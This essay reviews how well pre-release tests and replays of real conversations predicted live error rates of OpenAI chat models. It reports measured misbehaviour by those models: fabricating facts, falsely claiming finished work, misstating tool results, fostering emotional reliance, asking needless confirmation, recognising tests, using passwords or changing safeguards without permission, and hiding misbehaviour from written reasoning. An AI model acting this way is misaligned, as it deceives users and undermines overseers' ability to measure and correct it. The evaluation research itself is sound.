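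Safeguards probably explain little of the gap of 60 to 1,200 times between the test and live error rates. OpenAI runs the difficult tests on the model alone, without the other systems that can block or change a response in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also estimates live rates for the model alone, and the company expected the real rates to be lower because of these safeguards. But in ten of eleven categories, the live rates that Williams and colleagues later measured were higher than the estimates. Either the safeguards rarely changed these responses, or the measurement counted what the model wrote before a safeguard acted.

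### Why published prevalence figures don't solve the equation

OpenAI did publish a prevalence for three subjects in its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations. Dividing GPT-5.4's live error rate by this prevalence gives a tentative estimate of how often the model fails when the situation arises. The table shows these estimates next to the model's failure rates in OpenAI's dynamic benchmarks, which use simulated users.

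| Subject | Messages per 100,000 (October 2025) | GPT-5.4's live errors per 100,000 | Implied failure rate | Failure rate with simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50 | 3.7 | 7% | 2.3% |
| Psychosis or mania | 10 | 5.2 | 52% | 1.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 30 | 32.1 | 107% | 1.5% |

A failure rate of 107% is impossible. The other two rates are hardly credible, because they would mean that GPT-5.4 fails more often with ordinary users than with simulated users designed to make it fail.

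The October prevalence estimates and the error rates are not comparable. The estimates describe ChatGPT's users in general, while the error rates come from March 2026 and cover only one reasoning model. The estimates also measure what users write, and the error rates measure what the model writes. A response can encourage emotional dependence, for example, even if the user has shown no sign of it.

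False alarms could distort the result too. Just three per 100,000 responses would account for most of the 3.7 for self-harm.

A developer could avoid these problems by taking both factors from the same sample. OpenAI could count how many of the roughly 700,000 sampled responses to GPT-5.4's users followed a message about self-harm, and how many of those were errors. Publishing both counts would show how often the model makes errors when users raise the subject, which neither the test rate nor the live rate shows.

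### Whether difficult tests predict the direction of change

A difficult test could still be useful if it predicted whether a new model would make more or fewer errors in live use. The four models and nine categories give 27 changes from one model to the next. According to Williams and colleagues, the difficult tests correctly predicted the direction of 16 of these changes.

Small changes in live rates can be chance, so the 13 cases in which the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 are more informative. The tests were right in seven of these. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where every model had a test error rate of 0.0% and the test could not predict any change. Without these ties, the tests were right in seven of ten cases. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 17% of the time. (Replaying real conversations with the new model, the subject of the next section,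 got 12 of the 13 right.)

Even some of the large changes may be due to chance. The samples for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 contained about 200,000 responses each, so when the extremism rate fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000, the number of flagged responses fell from about four to about two.

The record looks worse with scores OpenAI published later. Williams and colleagues took the test scores from the March 2026 system card. In April, OpenAI published new scores for the older models. All nine of GPT-5.4's scores were the same as before, but several of the others had changed a lot. For instance, GPT-5.1's error rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 16.3% to 1.0%.

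OpenAI explains that such scores come from the latest versions of the older models and can vary somewhat. The test itself also seems to have changed. In March, the violence scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were consistent with a set of 55 conversations, while GPT-5.4's score and all later scores are consistent with a set of 65. The March comparison between GPT-5.4 and its predecessors may therefore have used different sets of conversations.

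This affects two of the seven correct predictions. With the March scores, the test error rate for hate rose from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4, and the live rate also rose, more than doubling. With the April score for GPT-5.2, the test error rate instead fell from 7.3% to 5.7%. The same reversal happened for sexual content involving minors. If the April scores are used wherever they exist, the tests correctly predicted the direction of five of the 13 large changes, or five of ten without the ties, which is no better than chance.

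The tests also gave a poor idea of the size of the changes. In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1's safety on the difficult tests as "comparable" to GPT-5's, with slight declines for the Thinking version. In live use, the rate for harassment then more than doubled, from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000, and the rate for hate more than tripled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported statistically significant improvements for GPT-5.4 in self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing. Both live rates did fall, but much less than the test rates:

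| Category | Test errors, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Live errors per 100,000, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% (−72%) | 5.0 to 3.7 (−26%) |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% (−100%) | 13.2 to 11.4 (−14%) |

### Simulated long conversations

The dynamic benchmarks are the most relevant of OpenAI's tests to long conversations, and they can be checked in the same way. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on all three:

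| Subject | Errors with simulated users, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Live errors per 100,000, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 4.7% to 1.5% | 12.6 to 32.1 |
| Mental health | 2.5% to 1.5% | 3.5 to 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 4.5% to 2.3% | 5.1 to 3.7 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the error rate for emotional reliance fell by two thirds on the test but rose to about two and a half times its earlier level in live use. The live increase, from about 25 flagged responses in 200,000 to about 225 in 700,000, is too large to be chance. The live increase for mental health could be chance, because GPT-5.2's rate is based on only about seven flagged responses.

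GPT-5.4 may still be better than GPT-5.2 in long conversations about emotional reliance. The live samples include conversations of every length, so more errors in short ones could hide an improvement in long ones. The users may also have changed between the GPT-5.2 sample, from December and January, and the GPT-5.4 sample, from March. But a reader who saw only the test results would have expected the live rate to fall.

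### Fitting a line from test scores to live rates

A more careful way to convert test rates is to use the history of each category. Williams and colleagues did this to see how well the difficult tests could predict GPT-5.4's live rates. For each category, they fitted the following equation to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(live rate) = α × log(test rate) + β

They then entered GPT-5.4's test rate to get an estimate of its live rate. The constant β accounts for the usual gap in that category, so the method doesn't need a single factor for all categories. The slope α determines how strongly the live rate follows the test rate. If α is 1, halving the test rate halves the live rate. If α is 0, the live rate doesn't depend on the test rate, and if α is negative, a lower test rate predicts a higher live rate.

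The table shows the estimates, with approximate slopes calculated from the published rates. It also includes GPT-5.2's live rate, because the simplest prediction is that the rate will not change.

| Category | Slope α | GPT-5.4's live rate, estimated from the test | GPT-5.2's live rate | GPT-5.4's actual live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | −1.0 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 0.4 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
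| Hate | 0.2 | 18.6 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.6 | 23.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 0.4 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | not meaningful | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 0.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Seven of the nine estimates are within a factor of about two of the actual rate, but most of this accuracy comes from the live rates of three earlier models, which the equation includes. GPT-5.2's live rate alone was closer to the actual rate in five of the nine categories, and where the fitted estimate was closer, the two differed little. Adding the test scores therefore barely improved the predictions, and it made them much worse in two categories.

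Three points are too few to estimate a line's slope and intercept reliably. For sexual content, the points happen to lie almost exactly on a line, but its slope is negative, so worse test scores lead to lower predicted live error rates. Because GPT-5.4 had a worse test score, the equation predicted only about half its actual rate. Even with this close fit, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −3 to +1.

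Test rates of zero cause a further problem because zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues replace each rate of K errors in N cases with (K + ½) / (N + 1), a standard correction called Jeffreys smoothing. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the test for non-violent wrongdoing, so its estimate depended on the added half error. That estimate was about 16 times too low. One error on the test would have tripled the smoothed test rate and multiplied the estimate by about 2.4.

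The three earlier models also made no errors on extremism. Their smoothed rates could differ only if the number of test cases differed, so the line for this category reflects test size, not model behaviour.

The comparison was also not completely blind. Williams and colleagues registered the method in advance, but they had already seen GPT-5.4's live rates when they found a mistake in how they had applied it. Correcting the mistake improved the estimates from the tests.

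Adding more models would make the line more reliable only if the test stayed the same, and OpenAI's tests keep changing. A developer would have to rerun the older models on each new version of the test and measure the live error rate again whenever the grader changed.

### Factual errors and bias

Williams and colleagues could compare test and live rates only for unsafe content, because the difficult tests don't cover the study's other categories. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the most common errors. In 322 of every 100,000 live responses, GPT-5.4 presented information as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise, and in 259 it claimed to have done something it had not. Both rates are higher than the rate for any kind of unsafe content in the study.

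GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's test of factual errors, which uses conversations that users flagged. Yet OpenAI's estimate for ordinary ChatGPT conversations suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often. The company suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms for fabrication. The measures also count different things, since a date that is mistaken but not made up is an error in the first but not a fabrication in the second. Both results can therefore be true, and neither gives the rate of ordinary factual mistakes in live use.

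OpenAI does use a single conversion factor for bias. Its test compares responses to users with typically male and typically female names, using more than 600 prompts that produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI describes the prompts as ten times more difficult than ordinary use and divides the result by ten, so GPT-5.4's published score of 0.0088 corresponds to 0.088 on the test. The factor may have been about right for GPT-4o-mini, but different prompts probably produce bias in newer models, and the ratios for unsafe content show how much such a factor can vary.

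### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash, an assistant built for mental health support, on four published safety test sets and then examined 20,000 real conversations with it. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, so they had an interest in a good result.

They repeated the prompts in each test set 100 times or more and used GPT-4o as the grader. These are Ash's results on suicide and self-harm, with eating disorders included in the set of clearly unsafe requests:

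| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions about suicide | Answering the question directly | 11.3% |
| 10 requests about suicide and self-harm | Enabling or normalising harm | 0.4% |
| The same requests, followed by "This is for a presentation" | Enabling or normalising harm | 10.0% |
| Clearly unsafe requests | An unsafe response | 0.05% |
| Scripted jailbreaks of 9 to 11 turns | Providing methods of self-harm or suicide | 0.1% |

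These rates differ by a factor of more than 200, although they all come from the same model and concern much the same subject. The 11.3% is not really an error rate, because some of the 30 questions are harmless and appropriate to answer directly, such as how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. Ash answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions directly, while the three GPT-5 models in the comparison answered all of them directly.

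For the live audit, Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to the use of their data. In live use, Ash has a second safeguard that the tests left out, a separate classifier that checks the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects a risk. A conversation counted as a failure if the user was at risk of suicide or self-harm and neither the banner nor Ash itself provided such resources.

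A language model read every conversation four times and flagged 800 as possibly involving a risk. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists reviewed the other 344 and found a real risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, Ash itself had given crisis resources. The remaining three concerned self-harm, not suicide, and Stamatis and colleagues consider them borderline. In one, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message.

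Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015%. Stamatis and colleagues also give a rate of 0.38%, which is three out of the 800 flagged conversations. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, and excluding those raises the rate to three in 536, or 0.56%.

Because all of these counts come from the same conversations, they can be used to split the live rate into its parts:

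- About 2.7% of conversations involved a risk (536 of 20,000).
- The classifier missed about 15% of these (80 of 536).
- Ash itself failed in about 3.8% of the conversations that the classifier missed (3 of 80).

Multiplying the three gives the live rate of 0.015%. The rarity of the situation reduces the rate about 37-fold, and the classifier reduces it by a further factor of almost seven. The model's own failure rate of 3.8%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 11%, is well within the range of the test results. The audit therefore gives no clear evidence that the test cases were harder than real ones, but the 80 conversations may have been unusually difficult because the classifier had missed them.

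The comparison has a serious weakness because the tests and the audit count different errors. The tests mostly check for harmful content, while the audit checks for missing crisis resources. A response that gave a hotline number along with dangerous information would fail most of the tests but pass the audit. Stamatis and colleagues warn against judging safety only by whether a response mentions a hotline.

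The live rate is also a lower limit, as they point out, because nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the language model did not flag. The threshold was stricter in December, when a conversation had to be flagged in at least three of the four readings instead of one. If 0.1% of the unflagged conversations involved a risk and half of those users received no crisis resources, there would be about 13 failures instead of three.

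## Replaying real conversations to predict live error rates

A developer can estimate a new model's live error rate before release by giving it the histories of real user conversations with an earlier model. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. The errors covered in this section include unsafe responses and misleading behaviour, such as inventing the result of a web search.

### From a sample of conversations to a forecast

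Williams and colleagues use five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of user turns from recent live use of the current model. For each one, they keep the history up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response, in software that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
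4. They fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have it judge the new responses. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same grader to the new model's live responses and compare the result with the forecast.

Suppose a user had thirty exchanges with GPT-5.2 about a legal dispute, and the sample contains the user's twelfth message. GPT-5.4 receives the conversation through that message, including GPT-5.2's eleven earlier responses, and writes one response. The user never sees it, so nobody knows how they would have reacted.

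Because the sample is representative, the flagged share estimates the live error rate directly, without the conversion that a difficult test set requires.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four Thinking models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including eleven kinds of unsafe content. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the live rates.

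The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the live rate of a kind of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but this figure applies only to these large changes. Of the 14 smaller changes, some of which were probably due to chance, the replay predicted eight correctly and the difficult tests predicted nine.

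The sizes of the forecasts were also fairly accurate. Across 60 combinations of model and category, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the live rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5×, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

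The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's live rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
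| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive forecast was for tool results. Their rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the replay predicted the new level almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to calculate while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

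The forecasts were also too low for eight of the eleven kinds of unsafe content, and too high for only two. A developer that used these forecasts to decide on a release would have expected a somewhat safer model than users got.

### Compared with simpler forecasts

The replay, like the difficult tests, did not clearly beat a forecast that error rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, that forecast's median error was also about 1.5×, and its correlation with the live rates was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the replay (calculated from the published rates). A high correlation mostly reflects the fact that fabricated facts are far more common than, say, help with self-harm, which GPT-5.2's live rates already showed.

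Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the replay would do better than the no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of errors. If the forecast error rate is p and the grader flags K of N responses, the score is:

−(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

The replay scored lower (better) than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results didn't support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Common behaviours have the most influence on this average. The replay would have had the better average without the fabricated facts category, where the no-change forecast was much more accurate.

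The replay's prediction was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Singling out the categories with large changes favours the replay somewhat, because a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong there, and developers don't know in advance which rates will change. But a no-change forecast can never predict an increase, and developers test models before release mainly to find out about increases.

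Replay's advantage over difficult tests is less certain than it first appears. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues first registered, on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, were better on average than estimates from the difficult tests, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). After the release, the researchers made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the live error rates. The new forecasts were clearly better than the estimates from the difficult tests (p = 0.006).

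When the team corrected its mistake in the estimates from the difficult tests, p rose to 0.047. The replay did better in six of nine categories in the final analysis. Because the correction came so late, Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat this result as confirmatory, even though p is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong number, the replay had slightly outperformed the no-change forecast.

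### Errors from the software and from the old histories

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software doesn't behave like the live product, or because users' conversations with the new model differ from the old ones. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on histories from its own live use. The total error then splits into two factors:

forecast / live rate = (forecast / own-history replay) × (own-history replay / live rate)

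The forecast and the own-history replay use the same model and software, so, apart from chance, any difference between them comes from the histories. A difference between the own-history replay and the live rate comes from the software.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the software. With perfect software, the largest error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was a difference between the systems that generated replayed and live responses, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will write.

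The histories seem to have mattered more for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues don't discuss this split for that model, but their table of predicted directions apparently contains the necessary rates, again per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's histories (the forecast) | GPT-5.2 on its own histories | GPT-5.2's live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |
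| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

For violent wrongdoing, the software caused almost no error, but the old histories made the forecast four times too low. The replay got the direction of only one large change wrong, the rise in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and the old histories explain that error too. The histories caused a larger error than the software in seven of the table's nine categories of unsafe content. Some of the numbers are small (the self-harm forecast is based on about two flagged responses), but the differences for sexual content and violent wrongdoing are too large to be due to chance.

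The histories may have mattered so much because users asked the two models for different things. GPT-5.1's conversations came from November and early December 2025, and GPT-5.2's from mid-December and January. Using the most recent conversations would reduce this problem, and Williams and colleagues now think they should probably have done that instead of sampling from each model's whole period of use. GPT-5.2's own earlier responses may also have made its later ones worse. A model that has already begun an explicit story will probably continue it, but the same model may refuse if the history contains a refusal by GPT-5.1. The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

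### Errors that build up with the new model

The second explanation points to the method's most important limit for long conversations. The new model writes only one response, and an older model wrote all the earlier ones. The replay therefore measures:

forecast = Σ P_old(h) × e_new(h)

The live rate is:

live rate = Σ P_new(h) × e_new(h)

As in the formula for fixed-history tests, P(h) is the probability of history h and e(h) is the probability of an error after it.

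Suppose a new model confirms a user's delusion in 10 of every 100,000 responses when its previous response did not, and in 80% of responses when its previous response did. Its error rate starts at 10 per 100,000, reaches about 45 by the tenth response, and levels off near 50. Suppose also that in the old model's conversations, only 5 in 100,000 of the preceding responses had confirmed a delusion. Replaying those conversations with the new model would predict a rate late in a conversation of about 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 per 100,000, less than a third of the true rate.

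Replay can also overestimate the live error rate. If the old model confirmed delusions in 50 per 100,000 responses, and the new one starts doing so in only 2 per 100,000 but is just as likely to continue once it has started, replay would predict about 42 per 100,000. The true rate would level off at 10, because the new model would rarely start confirming delusions and so would have fewer to continue than it does in the old model's histories.

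The overall accuracy of the forecasts is little help in detecting this. Suppose 5% of all responses come late in long conversations, and the error rate for the rest is 10 per 100,000. In the first example, the live average would then be 12 per 100,000 and the forecast 10.2. The live average would be about 18% above the forecast, which is well within the method's usual range of error, even though the live rate late in long conversations would be more than three times its forecast.

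Replaying a model on its own histories doesn't reveal the problem either, because those histories already contain the errors that built up. In the first example, this replay would give 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50, which matches the live error rate.

Of the seven behaviours in the table for GPT-5.4, emotional reliance may be the most likely to build up over time. An assistant that has been affectionate for weeks may be less likely to stay within proper limits than one that continues from another model's cooler responses. The live rate of emotional reliance was three times the forecast. Old histories caused an error of at most about 2.5× in any category, so they could explain a large part of this gap, but not all of it.

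Williams and colleagues simulate a single response, which they acknowledge may miss how the model and the user adapt to each other. They report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no numbers and don't say how many turns they simulated. If they judged the result by the average over all responses, they could have missed even a large improvement for late responses. They would also have needed a simulated user to write the new user turns, and its mistakes may have cancelled out some of the gain. OpenAI says in its announcement of the method that simulating several turns may still be an important way to make it more realistic.

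OpenAI could test for the problem with data it already has by grouping both forecasts and live rates by the number of earlier responses in the conversation. First responses have none before them, so any forecast error in that group must come from the software or from what users write. If the forecasts become less accurate as the number of earlier responses grows, errors are probably building up in a way the replay misses.

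A gradual release would allow a cleaner experiment. The developer could randomly assign users to the old or new model during the same weeks and replay the new model on the old model's conversations. Both groups would start with the same kinds of problems, so any later difference between their histories would come from the models. After using an own-history replay to correct for the software, the developer could compare the replay's forecast with the new model's live error rate at the second, tenth and fiftieth responses, again sampling late responses more heavily.

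The developer could then test whether longer simulations predict late error rates better than the single-response replay does, and so justify the extra computation. The new model could continue from the same real histories for ten or twenty turns with a simulated user, and the developer could compare its late error rates with those in the randomly assigned users' conversations.

### Whether the model recognises the test

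The bias from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, depends on how often it occurs and how much it changes the model's behaviour:

measured error rate = w × error rate when aware + (1 − w) × error rate when unaware

Here w is the share of test cases in which the model is aware of being tested. If w is 25% and the model makes no errors in those cases, the measured error rate will be a quarter lower than if the model were never aware of being tested.

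Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations, replayed conversations, and six kinds of traditional test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, the detector, read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other graders checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test (a test for deception and similar misbehaviour) or discussed more generally how someone might grade or monitor the model.

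| Source | Detector classed it as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning discusses grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

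For each of the six kinds of traditional test, the detector classified 98.9–100% of transcripts as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people who were trying out the model or doing homework.

The detector identified replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones, which gives replay a clear advantage over tests that are easier to recognise. But the detector's figures show only that a model can recognise a test when asked. It recognised nearly all of the mathematics transcripts as tests, yet the reasoning in them rarely discussed grading. A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently.

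The result doesn't explain why OpenAI's difficult test sets poorly predicted live changes. Those sets also consist of real conversations, and OpenAI says tests of this kind don't have the same problem with evaluation awareness. The comparison didn't include the dynamic benchmarks, so it gives no figure for evaluation awareness in OpenAI's tests of long conversations.

### Forecasts in system cards

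OpenAI has published forecasts from replays in several system cards. In April 2026, it called the method "still experimental" in the GPT-5.5 card and warned that some estimates had significant biases. By July it was more confident, and in the GPT-5.6 card it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much unsafe content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected sexual content to rise by 40%, to about 0.07% of responses, and bad responses about mental health to fall by roughly 40%, to about 0.02%.

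OpenAI based these predictions on the difference between two replays, one with each model, so that errors in the software would partly cancel out. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and made no correction for testing many categories. If it tested ten categories and none had really changed, about one would still appear significant on average.

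The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol found no calculator hacking. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the earlier replay underestimated the rate of the same behaviour by a factor of 21, although OpenAI has since improved the software. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own histories, the median error was 1.2× for unsafe content and 1.5× for other misbehaviour. These figures measure only the quality of the software, not how well the forecasts will hold for a new model's conversations.

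OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5. It had changed the replay software so much since April that it considered a fair check of the earlier forecasts infeasible, and it promised to prioritize such checks in later cards. Outside readers can't judge forecasts that nobody compares with the outcome, so the forecasts are much less useful to them. The sections on unsafe content and alignment in the GPT-6 Astra card contain neither a check of the GPT-5.6 forecasts nor a new forecast for ChatGPT.

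### Replays of coding tasks

The GPT-6 Astra card includes a replay of coding tasks by OpenAI employees. These are harder to replay than ordinary conversations because the model runs commands, edits files and contacts other systems. Rebuilding all of these systems as they were may be impossible, but letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

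OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the results of the tested model's actions. Williams and colleagues developed this method on about 120,000 coding tasks. A language model judge saw the real and replayed versions of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the replay for the real version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing, when the simulator also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services.

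OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader looked for severe actions, such as using a password or changing a safeguard without permission, and flagged 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53% (95% interval roughly 30–70%).

But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original tasks, which several models had carried out, was 0.76%. The replays were still fairly realistic, since the judge mistook GPT-6 Astra's for real tasks 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement, unless GPT-6 Astra often recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

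Hidden reasoning could also affect the comparison. The grader judges these tasks by the model's written reasoning, and according to the same card, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in that reasoning. Part of the fall could therefore be due to the grader missing severe actions.

The earlier replay for GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted more severe actions than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported these findings and described deployment simulation as a replay of real users' chats. But the findings about GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding what users intended came from employees' coding tasks, and OpenAI cautions that they do not directly measure safety for outside users.

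### Replaying a public collection

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the publication of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the live rates. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower live rate, they were right 63.9% of the time, only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

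*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between predicted and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to detect a 50% increase in one of them.

Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour closely tied to tool use or multi-step tasks than for the rest. These six include the four most common kinds in GPT-5.4's live use: fabricating facts, claiming to have finished work, concealing uncertainty and misstating tool results. WildChat is therefore least reliable for predicting the misbehaviour that users are most likely to meet. One exception was calculator hacking by GPT-5.1, which appeared in the WildChat replay at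 about the same rate as in live use.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error in predicting misleading behaviour rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but predictions of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

A public collection of conversations also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat histories to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in simulated conversations, the two methods gave the same order for 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure common faults, such as invented facts, rather than the rare and serious ones that Petri is designed to find.

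They also warn that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the grader to o3 changed the order of only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a grader from another company would be a better check.

WildChat is of little use for studying long conversations. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% were a single greeting. That leaves only about 33,000 of the 100,000 histories with three or more user turns, and the number with fifty must be far smaller. People may also be less willing to make their most personal conversations public. Sheahan and Carroll call for new public collections that include long conversations, tool use and several sessions by the same user.
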